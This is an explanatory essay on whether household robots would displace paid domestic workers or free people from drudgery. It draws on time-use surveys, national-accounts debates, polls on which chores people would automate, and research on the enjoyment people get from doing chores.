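# Household robots and chores: displaced labour or freedom from drudgery?

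## Household chores, who does them, and two arguments about robots

A couple might do their own laundry every Sunday and pay a cleaner to come for three hours every Friday. All of this is housework, but only the cleaner is paid for it. A general-purpose household robot, one machine that can do many different chores in an ordinary home, might take over some of each job. If the robot folds the laundry, the couple get part of their Sunday back and nobody's income changes. If it also mops the floors, they may stop hiring the cleaner, who then loses three hours' pay a week.

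*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) puts worldwide sales of household robots at 18.6 million in 2019, counting machines such as robot vacuums and floor mops. Each of those machines does one job, but newer robots have arms, and their makers want them to fold laundry, wipe counters and load dishwashers. A few homes have one, mostly with a remote human operator who sees through its cameras and moves its arms. Whether such robots would relieve people of tedious labour or take paid work away from them depends a good deal on facts about housework itself, starting with what counts as work when nobody pays for it.

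### Telling housework from leisure

Economists call the couple's laundry household production: goods and services that a household makes for its own use with its own unpaid time, such as meals, clean clothes and tidy rooms. Leisure also takes unpaid time at home, and the economist Margaret Reid proposed a way to separate the two in her 1934 book on household production. *Margaret Gilpin Reid y las economías no monetarias* (Carrasco, 2016) reproduces her definition, under which an unpaid activity is household production if market goods or a paid outsider could replace it, given enough income, a suitable market and the household's willingness to delegate. Under this third-person criterion, called the third-party criterion in much of the literature, an unpaid activity is work if the household could pay someone else to do it with the same result. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis gives the examples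 of childcare, which many parents pay for, and watching television, which people would not pay someone else to do for them.

Ironing easily passes the test, because a shirt pressed by a laundry is as good as one pressed by its owner. Payne's *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, guidance for the international agencies that maintain national accounting rules, groups ironing with washing and drying as laundry services.

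Cooking for pleasure is a more awkward case. Someone who makes ravioli for fun could have ordered it instead, so the cooking counts as work. Payne acknowledges that some people find gardening a chore and others treat it as a pastime, but he recommends counting it as work either way, because statisticians cannot observe satisfaction directly and many people enjoy their paid jobs too. The second reason is a good one, since a baker's job still counts as work if the baker enjoys it.

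Playing with a child is the hardest case to classify, and the answer depends on the wording of the test. Payne includes play under childcare, alongside reading aloud and help with homework. According to Carrasco, Reid herself found it difficult to regard time that a parent enjoys with a child as domestic work, and she thought that running the household and buying the family's clothes were hard to delegate. Statisticians now mostly use the economist Hawrylyshyn's 1977 version, which requires that a hired person could provide the service without changing its utility to the household's members. A babysitter can build the same tower of blocks as a girl's father, but if she wanted him to build it, the utility has changed. On a strict reading, playing with her may not count as work, although keeping an eye on her does.

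Feminist economists have taken this point further. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that Reid's test judges activity outside the market by an implicit market standard. Carrasco adds that the market offers a poor substitute, or none, for much of what people do at home, because affection is part of it. This objection is somewhat persuasive for care but much less so for chores such as laundry.

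Another limitation of the criterion, for a discussion of robots, is that it picks out activities someone else could do but doesn't show whether anyone wants to be rid of them. The chores people do want to be rid of are drudgery, which is work that is repetitive, unpleasant and hard to avoid, and that the doer would hand over if the result stayed the same. Scrubbing a bath and making the Saturday ravioli both pass Reid's test. Scrubbing the bath is usually drudgery, but most of the value of making ravioli, to the cook, is a process benefit, the enjoyment or meaning a person gets from doing something, apart from its result. A robot that made the ravioli would supply the meal but remove that benefit.

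### Who does the chores

The main source on hours of housework is the time-use diary, in which people record what they did through a whole day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on interviews with about 6,100 people in 2025. On an average day, 87 percent of women and 75 percent of men did some household activity, which includes cleaning, cooking, laundry, gardening, repairs, pet care and household paperwork, but not shopping or childcare. On the days they did any, women spent 2.8 hours and men 2.1.

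The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population* breaks the total down by chore. The minutes below are averages for everyone aged 15 or older, including people who didn't do the chore that day.

| Activity, United States, 2025 | Men, minutes a day | Women, minutes a day | Men doing it on an average day | Women doing it on an average day |
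|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior cleaning | 12 | 27 | 16% | 31% |
| Laundry | 4 | 16 | 8% | 24% |
| Preparing food and drink | 25 | 41 | 55% | 68% |
| Kitchen and food cleanup | 5 | 13 | 16% | 34% |
| Lawn and garden | 16 | 8 | 11% | 9% |
| All household activities | 95 | 143 | 75% | 87% |

Cleaning, laundry and kitchen cleanup most closely match what makers of the new robots are aiming for. Together they take the average woman about 55 minutes a day and the average man about 21. A robot that did only these chores, and did them perfectly, could save her roughly six and a half hours a week and him two and a half. Cooking is the largest single item, and gardening is the only chore in the table that men do more of than women.

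These numbers may miss some chores because interviewers record only the main activity at any moment, apart from care of young children. A parent who sorts socks in front of the television may be recorded as watching television. The federal shutdown also left a gap in the diaries from September 30 to November 11, 2025. The Bureau reweighted later diaries to fill it and cannot say how much the gap affected the results, although past data show little seasonal variation.

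Women also do more of the unpaid work in other rich countries, sometimes by a much wider margin. The University of Oxford's *40% of time spent on mundane chores could be automated* reports that working-age men in the UK do about half as much unpaid domestic work as working-age women, and that Japanese men do 18 percent as much as Japanese women. These figures include care, so they are not exactly comparable with the American table. They are probably also older, since Hertog and colleagues, who studied the same two countries, used British diaries from 2014–15 and Japanese ones from 2016. In their samples, British and Japanese women differ little, and the difference between the countries comes mostly from the men. Japanese men might be reluctant to record chores they regard as unmanly, which may explain some of that difference. Hertog and colleagues also cite an estimate that working-age women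 do at least 60 percent of all unpaid work across high-income countries.

### What an unpaid hour is worth

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, includes cleaning done by a paid cleaner but leaves out the cleaning a couple does in their own home. The rule comes from the System of National Accounts, the international handbook for such statistics. In the draft of its 2025 edition, the United Nations accepts that cooking, cleaning and childcare at home are productive but gives several reasons for excluding them. A farmer can decide after the harvest whether to sell the crop or eat it, but a household decides to consume its own cleaning before doing it, so the service never reaches a market. Adding the very large value of unpaid work would also make it harder to see what is happening to prices and demand. And if cooking dinner at home counted, everyone who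 did it would be classed as self-employed, so almost nobody could be counted as unemployed.

GDP does include some home production. The OECD's *Including unpaid household activities* lists goods that people produce for themselves (such as the crops of subsistence farmers), the housing services that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, and the output of paid domestic staff. The United Nations draft chapter *Measuring well-being* calls the exclusion of unpaid household services a "significant limitation" of GDP as a measure of well-being.

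In standard economic statistics, the losses household robots cause paid workers are therefore much easier to see than the relief they bring unpaid ones. If a robot takes the cleaner's hours, her lost wages reduce measured income. If it takes over the couple's laundry, GDP includes the sale of the machine but not their free Sunday. Payne describes a related distortion in past figures, where GDP growth overstated the real increase in output as women moved into paid jobs and households bought services they had once produced themselves.

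Statisticians usually value unpaid chores such as laundry by replacement cost. They multiply the hours recorded in diaries by the wage of someone paid to do similar work. In an invented example, if a couple spend four hours a week on laundry and a laundry worker earns $16 an hour, their labour is worth $64 a week. A fuller account adds the wear on the washing machine. The main alternative, opportunity cost, uses what the person doing the chore could have earned instead. If the wife does the laundry and earns $45 an hour as an engineer, the same four hours are worth $180.

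Neither figure is the true value of housework. Carrasco points out that opportunity cost would price a man's ironing above a woman's because employers pay men more, even if he irons worse. She thinks replacement cost undervalues housework, because cleaners' wages are low and no outsider could replace everything a household does for itself. Payne worries that replacement cost may sometimes be too high, since an amateur can be slower than a professional, and suggests using a wage lower in the range for jobs such as home repairs. He still prefers replacement cost for national accounts. An opportunity-cost figure depends on who does the chore, and he considers it more useful to somebody deciding whether to do a chore or hire help.

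The totals are large by any method, but they vary widely. Payne cites a study of 25 OECD countries that valued unpaid labour, at replacement cost, at between 19 percent of GDP in Korea and 53 percent in Portugal. A later set of estimates, which also counted household equipment, ranged from 13.3 percent in the United States to 41.9 percent in Spain. These totals do not measure the size of a market for robots. Replacement cost is roughly what a person would earn for doing the chores instead of a robot. The amount the couple would pay to be rid of their laundry depends on how much they dislike it and what else they could do on a Sunday, and may be well below $64.

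### The argument that robots free people

The couple have no wage to lose from their laundry, and this makes the case for relief look easy. It still needs four premises.

1. Much housework is drudgery that people would give up.
2. Robots can do it at a price households will pay.
3. The total amount of housework then falls.
4. People use the time in ways they value more.

Some evidence counts against a strong version of the premise that chores are drudgery. Payne reports, from a 2013 module of the American survey, that people spent 14 percent of their unpaid work time in an unpleasant state of mind, compared with 27 percent of their paid work time. A stretch of time counts as unpleasant when the strongest bad feeling a person reports exceeds the strongest good one. The 14 percent figure includes childcare, which people enjoy more than scrubbing, and someone can fold towels in a good mood and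 still be glad to hand the job over. The figure therefore doesn't refute the premise, but it is evidence against treating all 143 minutes of a woman's daily chores as a burden.

The premise about ability and price combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. Researchers in Oxford and Tokyo asked 65 AI experts how much domestic work could be automated within ten years, and the average answer was 39 percent of the time it takes. This estimates automatability, the share of a task that a machine could take over. A household might still find such a machine too expensive and keep folding laundry by hand.

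Even a robot that works and sells could leave the total time spent on chores unchanged, if people start wanting cleaner floors or spend the time they save maintaining the robot. The time saved is also not always free time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else, and that household activities filled 1.2 of those hours. If a robot does the dishes during that time, the parent still has to stay near the child. This may be an improvement, but a smaller one than time free from both chores and childcare.

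### The argument that robots displace people

Displacement means the loss of paid hours, wages or jobs because a machine now does the task. Someone who does chores unpaid cannot be displaced in this sense, but can still lose something else. Law & Liberty's *Has the explosive growth of modern economies left the value of domestic work in marriage behind?* gives a historical example. When households of the 1830s and 1840s switched from spinning yarn to buying it, no woman lost a job, but the economic value of what some women did at home fell. That loss is real, but it differs from the loss to a paid cleaner who needs her wages for rent. The argument about the cleaner has three premises.

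1. Many people live by doing these chores.
2. Robots would replace them, and would not only serve homes that hire nobody.
3. Work created by the robots does not make up their loss.

The existence of a large workforce is the least controversial of these, since tens of millions of people worldwide earn their living in other people's homes. It is far less certain that robots would replace them. A robot displaces nobody in a home that never hired anyone. Households that do hire may keep the cleaner and ask her to do the windows, or they may cut her from three hours to two, which displaces some of her work even though she keeps the job.

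Household robots also create work, because people have to build them, repair them and, at present, steer many of them remotely. Offsetting these jobs against the lost ones can mislead. Total employment might hold steady while former cleaners end up poorer, because a new repair job in one city does not help a cleaner in another unless she can get that job or one like it.

### How both can be true

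Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot saves three hours of chores a week in each of a hundred homes. Ninety of them hire nobody, so 270 unpaid hours disappear. The other ten pay a cleaner for those three hours and now let her go, so 30 paid hours disappear, which might be one cleaner's whole working week. Nine hours of unpaid chores have gone for every hour of lost pay, and one person has lost her living, and neither fact cancels the other. The gain is spread across ninety households at three hours each, while the loss falls on one person who may have little to fall back on.

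The balance between paid work lost and time freed depends heavily on who buys the robots. In the ten homes that had a cleaner, a robot frees hardly any time because the owners were not doing the cleaning. They save her fee, less the cost of the machine. These homes may well be among the first customers, since they already pay to avoid cleaning. If only they bought robots, the cleaner would lose her 30 hours of work, but households would not gain the 270 hours of relief from chores.

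Both arguments depend on whether a robot can do the chores well enough at a price somebody accepts. That price differs from home to home. A household that employs a cleaner would compare the robot's price with her wage, and would also have to count the other things she notices and puts right. A household without a cleaner would have to decide whether the robot is worth the money when its members now do the chores for nothing. Cleaners also do their own laundry at home, and one who has lost work to a robot has less money to spend on a machine that would do it.

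## Which chores people want a machine to do

The argument that robots free people starts from the premise that much housework is drudgery. A chore can be drudgery because it takes a lot of time, feels unpleasant, is monotonous, strains the body or is hard to avoid, and these don't always go together. Cooking takes more time than any other chore in the American diaries, but many people enjoy it. Ironing is monotonous, but a household can stop doing it. Unblocking a drain is foul, but it takes ten minutes twice a year. A robot that cooks should therefore appeal most if people mainly want to save time, and one that cleans the bathroom if they mainly want to avoid unpleasant work.

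### Asking people to rate 2,000 tasks

The most detailed ratings come from roboticists. In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the public choose the everyday activities for testing robots in simulation. They collected about 2,000 tasks from time-use surveys and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents rated tasks in batches of 50, scoring how much they wanted a robot to do each one from 1 to 10. To catch careless answers, the researchers repeated four questions in each batch and rejected anyone who gave clearly different answers to two or more of them.

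The average rating was 5.16, slightly below the middle of the scale, so respondents were far from wanting a robot to do everything. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. In a pilot, Li and colleagues tried the words "assistant" and "automation" in place of "robot" and found no significant difference. This suggests the ratings mostly reflect a wish to hand the task over rather than a liking for robots.

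The list has gaps because the researchers first removed every task their simulation could not represent. These included tasks involving other people, so the ratings can't show whether parents want help with childcare. They also removed steaming clothes, which may matter for laundry, since many people dislike pressing clothes.

### Time, happiness and pain

Ray, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Automate This?*, used these ratings to study why people want some tasks automated more than others. They count 1,949 respondents, although Li and colleagues had reported 1,461. They matched the ratings to two US government datasets from 2021, the American Time Use Survey and its well-being module, in which people rate three of the previous day's activities from 0 to 6 for happiness, meaning, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness. The ratings cover narrow tasks such as changing sheets, but the time-use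 data use broad categories such as interior cleaning, so the researchers sorted the tasks into those categories and averaged the ratings within each. This gave them roughly 50 activities, 20 of them household activities.

They compared the activities by rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for reverse orders. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose the chores people want a robot to do are, from most to least wanted, scrubbing the bath, dishes, laundry and cooking, and the order from most to least tiring is laundry, scrubbing the bath, dishes and cooking. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4.

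The table gives the correlations Ray and colleagues found between the wish to automate an activity and each of their measures. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no relation.

| Measure | Part of drudgery it bears on | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Time consumed | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Happiness | Unpleasantness | −0.36* | −0.27 | −0.36* |
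| Stress | Unpleasantness | 0.22 | 0.32* | 0.02 |
| Sadness | Unpleasantness | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| Pain | Physical strain | 0.30* | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Tiredness | Physical strain | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Meaning | None directly | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The time people spend on an activity has almost no relation to how much they want a robot to do it. People are keener to automate activities that make them less happy and, less clearly, those that cause pain. The correlation with happiness is modest, at −0.36, and accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the ranks. Monotony and compulsion are missing from the table because the well-being module has no question about either.

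Of the 20 household activities, preparing food and drink takes the most time and ranks eighth for happiness, but it is the one people least want to automate. Kitchen clean-up ranks 18th for happiness and second for the wish to automate, behind exterior cleaning. Many people apparently like cooking but would be happy for a robot to clean up.

### How far to trust the correlations

The correlation between time and the wish to automate depends heavily on cooking. It is 0.19 across the 20 household activities, based on the ranks that Ray and colleagues publish. Without cooking, it rises to 0.39, while the correlation between happiness and the wish to automate hardly changes, from −0.36 to −0.34. With so few activities, none of these figures is clearly different from zero, but people may still care about time for chores other than cooking.

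The measure of time is also crude. It averages over the whole population, including people who didn't do the activity that day, so a job that takes a few people all afternoon counts as brief. It would not reflect the motive of someone who wants a robot because repairing the car takes all Saturday.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for a link between how happy people are doing an activity and whether they want a robot to do it. The correlation is just as strong among household activities alone, so it is less likely to come only from the sports and other leisure on the full list, which people enjoy and don't want to give to a robot.

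A more serious worry is that some of these correlations arose by chance. Ray and colleagues calculated 42 of them, for seven measures in six groups: everyone, women, men and three income bands. If there were no real relationships, about two of the 42 would still pass the 5 percent threshold. Six passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the groups overlap, because every man also counts in the results for everyone. A strict correction would divide the threshold by 42, and none of the six would then pass. The pain correlation looks especially doubtful because it disappears among women. The difference between women and men on stress could easily be due to chance too. Ray and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, which seems right.

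The people who rated their happiness were not the people who rated the tasks, so the study can show that activities with low average happiness attract more demand for robots, but not that a person who hates laundry wants a laundry robot. It also does not establish that unhappiness causes the demand. A toilet's dirt may both make people unhappy while they clean it and make them want a robot to do it.

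Only 35 respondents had high incomes, about 2 percent of those whom Ray and colleagues could classify by income. Each rated 50 tasks, so together they gave fewer ratings than there were tasks in the survey. Their answers hint that they are more inclined than other people to automate activities they enjoy, but this is very weak evidence. The shortage of high-income respondents matters because people with money will probably get household robots first.

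### Men and women want different chores gone

Men rank laundry and sewing higher as jobs for robots than women do, while women rank repairs, gardening, and heating and cooling higher than men do. In general, the more time men spend on an activity relative to women, the less they want to automate it relative to women. This correlation, −0.42, is statistically one of the firmest results in the paper. Ray and colleagues suggest that each sex may want someone or something else to do the jobs it ranks higher.

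British data support this only in part. YouGov's *Cooking, decluttering and tidying up are chores Britons are more likely to enjoy doing* reports a poll of adults (2,287 of them, according to the local news site The Manc). Taking the bins out fits the pattern, since 42 percent of women dislike it, compared with 22 percent of men, and women are more likely never to do it. Laundry fits too, because women like it more than men do. Washing up does not fit, since 38 percent of women dislike it and only 21 percent like it, while men are slightly more likely to like it than dislike it. More women than men also dislike ironing and cooking. The poll gives little reason to think that doing a chore more often makes people mind it less, though people who dislike a chore may not want a robot to do it.

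Surveys of which chores people want a robot to do can overstate the demand for relief from drudgery, because some respondents don't do the chores themselves. A husband may want a robot to do the laundry when his wife is the one who does it. Since women do most of the laundry, a survey that counts both sexes equally gives a lot of weight to people who rarely do it. The best evidence would come from asking people which chores they do and whether they would give those up, and Ray and colleagues recommend that future studies collect these answers from the same people.

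### How housework feels

Housework is rarely the worst part of people's day. In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the day reconstruction method, asking about 900 employed women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Housework ranked near the bottom, above only paid work and commuting, and preparing food ranked several places higher. These results fit the later American finding that unpaid work is less often unpleasant than paid work, and the gap between cooking and cleaning in the 2021 data.

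Britons like some chores much more than others. YouGov found that 57 percent like cooking and 18 percent dislike it. More people also like than dislike tidying, vacuuming and doing the laundry. Only about one in six like cleaning the bathroom, dusting or ironing, and more than 40 percent dislike each of them.

Ironing is arguably the most hated chore in Britain, where a quarter of people dislike it a lot. But 20 percent never iron, compared with about 7 percent who never dust or never clean the bathroom. A robot that irons would save that 20 percent no work, although some of them might like having their clothes ironed. Hardly anyone can give up washing dishes, so a robot that washed them could relieve more people, even though fewer hate the job.

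### Who wants a robot at home

Polls that ask about household robots in general find the public fairly evenly divided. *Smart Home* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a representative telephone poll of 1,159 people in which 48 percent could imagine having a humanoid robot at home and 47 percent could not. In GFU and Oliver Wyman's online study *Hier Sind die Roboter* (2025), 36 percent favoured help from a robot within five to ten years and 37 percent opposed it. In the United States, 38 percent of the 1,247 adults YouGov polled in January 2025 were interested in a household robot. Industry bodies sponsored both German studies and benefit if demand looks strong, yet neither study found a clear majority in favour.

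These answers reflect how people feel about robots as well as about chores. In the Bitkom poll, 53 percent worried about giving up control in their own home and 46 percent would find a humanlike robot there creepy. People who hate mopping might still refuse a robot for these reasons. The share who see a robot as a real relief in everyday life, 41 percent, is a closer measure of how many want to be rid of their chores, but it also depends on what people imagine the robot can do.

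Many people who like the idea of a household robot would not pay much for one. About a third of Americans in the YouGov poll would spend less than $500. Germans seem more willing to pay. According to Bitkom's *Humanoide Haushaltsroboter wären vielen mehrere Tausend Euro wert* (2026), 28 percent would pay at least 5,000 euros. Poll respondents don't have to spend the money, however, so fewer might actually pay that much.

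In the United States, 33 percent of women were interested in a robot, compared with 43 percent of men, even though women do more housework. GFU and Oliver Wyman found hardly any difference between the sexes in Germany, but they found that people who already pay for help at home, such as a cleaner, are more open to robots. This makes it more plausible that the couple with a cleaner on Fridays would have a robot take over some of her hours as well as their own laundry.

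Online reader polls need more caution than representative ones. Live Science, a science news site, invited its readers to vote in *Have your say*, and over 600 people had voted by mid-September 2026. Live Science's *'I doubt my wife would approve of the job the robot did'* reports that 42 percent wanted a humanoid to do their chores and 36 percent did not trust one. The result resembles those of the representative polls, but only people who read about science and cared enough to click took part. The comments are more useful than the percentages. One reader would accept a robot but doubted his wife would approve of its work, and another told him to take over her household responsibilities for a year.

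Other pollsters ask what people expect, which is different from what they want. *未来家务大都靠机器人？* (戴, 2026) reports a China Youth Daily survey of 1,333 young people, nearly three-quarters of them in large cities, in which 72.5 percent thought robots would eventually do most housework. In an American poll reported by HuffPost (2013), 58 percent believed robots would be cleaning homes by 2030, but only 33 percent wanted a robot servant.

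### Which chores they would hand over

Polls about particular chores usually leave out people who don't want a robot at all. Bitkom asked only the 557 people who could imagine having a humanoid which tasks they would use it for (Rohleder, 2026, *Smart Home 2026*). Of these, 87 percent would use it for tidying and 49 percent for laundry, or roughly 42 percent and 24 percent of all German adults. YouGov's American figures are higher, at 93 percent for floors, 87 percent for dishes and 86 percent for laundry. These presumably also describe people interested in a robot, since only 38 percent of all adults were interested in one.

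The table shows the German answers alongside the American ranks and British opinions. Rank 1 means the strongest wish for a robot, or the most happiness, among the 20 household activities Ray and colleagues compared.

| Chore | Wish for a robot, US rank | Happiness, US rank | Britons who like / dislike it | Germans open to a humanoid who would use it for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen clean-up | 2 | 18 | Washing up: 25–31% / 24–31% | 64% (dishwasher) |
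| Indoor cleaning | 3 | 16 | Bathroom: 16–18% / 41–45%; vacuuming: 34% / 26% | 73% |
| Lawn and garden | 5 | 9 | Not asked | 51% |
| Laundry | 7 | 13 | Laundry: 32% / 22%; ironing: 16–18% / 43% | 49% |
| Tidying and putting things away | 18 | 12 | Tidying: 40% / 22–27% | 87% |
| Cooking | 20 | 8 | 57% / 18% | 60% |

The sources disagree most about tidying. It is the top choice of Germans who are open to a robot, but Americans rank putting things away near the bottom and Britons tend to like tidying. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. Bitkom asked Germans whether they could imagine using a robot for a task, and people can easily say yes to something they only mildly want, whereas the American respondents rated how much they wanted a robot to do it. The categories also differ, since putting away the shopping is a smaller job than clearing up after children.

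The evidence that people would give up a chore is strongest for cleaning. Americans report little happiness while cleaning and want a robot to do it, and most Germans who are open to a robot would use one for cleaning. Cleaning the bathroom is a better candidate for a robot than vacuuming the carpet, which a third of Britons like doing. The evidence is also fairly strong for kitchen clean-up, though Britons are split over washing up.

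Opinion on automating laundry is mixed, perhaps because washing machines already do the heaviest part. A young woman in the Chinese survey said she still had to take the clothes out, iron them and fold them, and she hoped a future machine would return them ready for the wardrobe. People who would keep doing the washing but have a machine do the ironing could give a mixed answer about laundry as a whole. Gardening also divides people. Americans rank it fairly high for how painful it is and how much they want it automated, but men, who do more of it, are less keen than women to give it up.

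Most Britons enjoy cooking, so the premise that chores are drudgery is weak here, although some people dislike it and would welcome a robot on a weeknight. There are also positive reasons for keeping a chore that happiness ratings may miss.

The chores that people most want a machine to do take up, on average, well under half of the time they spend on household activities. The evidence for this preference is best for cleaning and kitchen clean-up, which make up a little over a quarter of the average American woman's time on household activities and less than a fifth of the average man's. Adding laundry brings the shares to about 39 percent for women and 22 percent for men. Some people would also hand over the cooking, and others would rather clean their own bathroom.

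## Reasons people have for keeping boring chores

Someone who would rather clean their own bathroom than let a robot do it may distrust the robot, but they may also get something out of the cleaning itself, such as pride, calm or exercise. If so, they would lose that benefit even if the robot cleaned perfectly. The evidence for such benefits is generally better for cooking and making things than for cleaning.

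### Enjoying the work itself

The economist Thomas Juster argued in the 1980s that people's well-being depends partly on process benefits, the enjoyment they get from doing an activity, as well as on the results. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, contrast this view with Gary Becker's older economic model, in which cooking mattered only for the meal. In Becker's model, a free robot that cooked equally well would be pure gain.

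In Krueger and colleagues' model, giving a chore to a robot can lower a person's well-being. The model treats well-being over a day as U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + …, where each t is the length of an episode and each v is the average process benefit per hour during it. If the robot gets the same result, giving it an hour of chores changes the total by the v of whatever the person does instead, minus the v of the chore. Average happiness, which Krueger and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 6 in two surveys, can serve as a rough proxy for v.

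| Activity | US adults, phone survey, 2006 | Employed women in Texas, diary survey |
|---|---|---|
| Housework | 3.77 | 4.10 |
| Watching television | 3.91 | 4.32 |
| Preparing food | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| Relaxing | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| Socializing | 4.74 | 4.48 |
| Exercising | 5.09 | 4.77 |

In the phone survey, moving an hour from housework to socializing raises happiness by almost a full point, but moving it to television raises happiness by only 0.14. Moving an hour from cooking to television lowers happiness by 0.34. In the Texas figures, the same change raises it by 0.05, so the case for keeping the cooking is not secure even on average. The comparison is also crude, because happiness is only one part of a process benefit and an extra hour of socializing may be less enjoyable than the first.

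People are not very good at judging how much they enjoy a chore. Juster asked people to rate activities in general from 0 to 10, but Krueger and colleagues object that people may answer such a question by working out how much they ought to enjoy something. When Krueger and colleagues put a similar question to 252 women in Texas, child care came second out of 13 activities and housework 12th. In the diaries of comparable women, child care came only ninth, while housework was again near the bottom. Among British couples in 1986, how much people said they liked cooking explained only 10 percent of the variation in how much they enjoyed it while doing it. Polls such as YouGov's also ask about activities in general, so people's answers about loving or hating cooking may be a poor guide to what they would miss.

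Economists have also tried to infer whether people enjoy housework by checking whether they do more of it than their wages would predict. Stratton (2011), in *The Role of Preferences and Opportunity Costs*, calls the results of two such studies "at best weak" and isn't surprised, because they lumped cleaning together with hobbies such as gardening. She instead used a British survey from 2000–01 that asked 1,291 couples directly how much they liked laundry, ironing, cleaning and food shopping. On a scale from −1 (disliking all four a lot) to 1 (liking all four a lot), the average was close to zero, but people differed widely. A minority would apparently lose some enjoyment if a robot took over even these chores.

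Measures of happiness may also not capture everything people get from chores. FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranks 33 activities by how meaningful Americans found them in 2021. Housework ranked only 25th, but relaxing and leisure ranked 32nd. Someone who spends an hour on the sofa instead of vacuuming might be slightly happier but find the hour slightly less meaningful.

### Liking what one has made

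People tend to value an object more if they made it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, named this after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. They gave 52 students a plain storage box, either already built or in pieces to assemble, then asked them to bid for it. Students could buy the box if their bid matched or beat a randomly drawn price, which gave them a reason to bid what it was worth to them. Those who had assembled the box bid 78 cents on average, and those who received it built bid 48 cents. In a second experiment, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same amateur work and 27 cents for an expert's.

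The effect seems real but smaller than the early experiments suggest. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies and found that making or customizing something raised its value by 0.57 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies with weak results lowered the estimate to 0.38.

It is less clear that the effect applies to chores. In another experiment, Norton and colleagues gave pairs of students small Lego sets. Students who built a set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's, but the difference was not statistically clear among students who built their set and then took it apart. A mopped floor soon gets dirty again, so mopping seems more like building a set and taking it apart. Cooking dinner is a harder case. The food disappears too, but the cook made it for the family to eat and may not feel that anyone has undone the work. None of the studies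 Pelled lists had people clean anything. The closest involved meal kits, milkshakes and plates of fruit.

It is also unclear whether the effect is a benefit. Pelled calls it a cognitive bias, and people can overvalue a chest of drawers they hated assembling. Still, the students who built their storage boxes liked them more, and a person who prefers their own lumpy soup to a robot's perfect soup gets something from having made it. A robot could leave part of the job to the cook. Norton and colleagues retell the story that American housewives resisted instant cake mixes in the 1950s because the mixes made baking too easy, and that sales improved once manufacturers left the egg for the baker to add, though they accept that the egg may also have helped for other reasons.

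### Calm, daydreaming and exercise

The best-known evidence that a chore can be calming comes from *Washing Dishes to Wash the Dishes* (Hanley and colleagues, 2015), an experiment in which 51 college students washed dishes. Beforehand, one group read a passage by the Buddhist monk Thich Nhat Hanh about washing dishes for the sake of washing them, and the other read ordinary dishwashing instructions. *Acceptability, engagement, and preliminary efficacy of a college human physiology course*, which summarises the experiment, reports that the first group had 26 students and the second 25, and that they washed dishes for about six minutes.

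Students who paid attention to the smell of the soap and the warmth of the water while washing dishes reported 27 percent less nervousness and 25 percent more inspiration afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *Study suggests that washing dishes decreases stress* (2015). That headline is misleading, because the control group also washed dishes and reported no benefit. The experiment therefore supports paying attention in this way and, if anything, is evidence against washing up being calming by itself. It was also small, and it found improvements in particular moods, not in mood overall. Hanley, one of the researchers, told Fatherly he was surprised to find any effect.

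Later research makes it more plausible that people can meditate while doing chores. In *Sitting and Active Meditation Practice*, Goldberg, Jiwani and colleagues (2026) report a trial of 226 students in which brief mindfulness during everyday activity lowered stress more than copying out letters and numbers did. They also studied 26,532 users of a meditation app, who did 38 percent of their sessions during activities such as commuting or folding laundry. Users who meditated this way more often fared no worse, but they chose how to meditate, so active and sitting meditation may not be equally effective. A person whose robot folds the laundry could still meditate on the bus or sit and meditate in the time saved, so keeping the chore is most useful to people who would never set that time aside.

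Other people value dull chores because they can think about something else while doing them. Baird and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, asked people to list unusual uses for everyday objects, then set them the same problems again. Those who did an easy task in between improved more than those who did a demanding task, rested or had no break. The easy task also left the most room for the mind to wander. But Murray and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the link between mind-wandering and creativity and found no evidence for it. Irving and colleagues (2022), in *The Shower Effect*, linked mind-wandering to more ideas when people watched a fairly engaging film scene, but not when they watched a dull video of two men folding laundry. Watching someone fold laundry isn't the same as folding it, but there is little good evidence that boring chores make people more creative.

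Some chores also give people a little exercise. Washing dishes uses about twice as much energy as sitting still, and vacuuming uses a little over three times as much, which just counts as moderate activity by the usual standard. Many people don't go for a walk instead, though they would probably enjoy it more. In the phone survey, exercise had the highest happiness rating of the 14 activities and housework had the lowest. An older man who spends most of the day in a chair may move about mainly because the kitchen needs cleaning, and he might be worse off if a robot cleaned it.

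### Looking after people and teaching children

A mother who washes her daughter's football kit might call it looking after her daughter, but a time-use survey would record it as laundry. In the FlowingData ranking, caring for children in the household came third for meaning, far above housework. This could mean that people don't find chores very meaningful even when they do them for someone else, or that the housework category combines chores like washing the kit with a lot of dusting that people don't care about. A robot might free the mother to go to the match, but it would also remove one of the more reliable ways of showing affection. That loss would matter most to people who find it easier to cook for someone than to talk to them.

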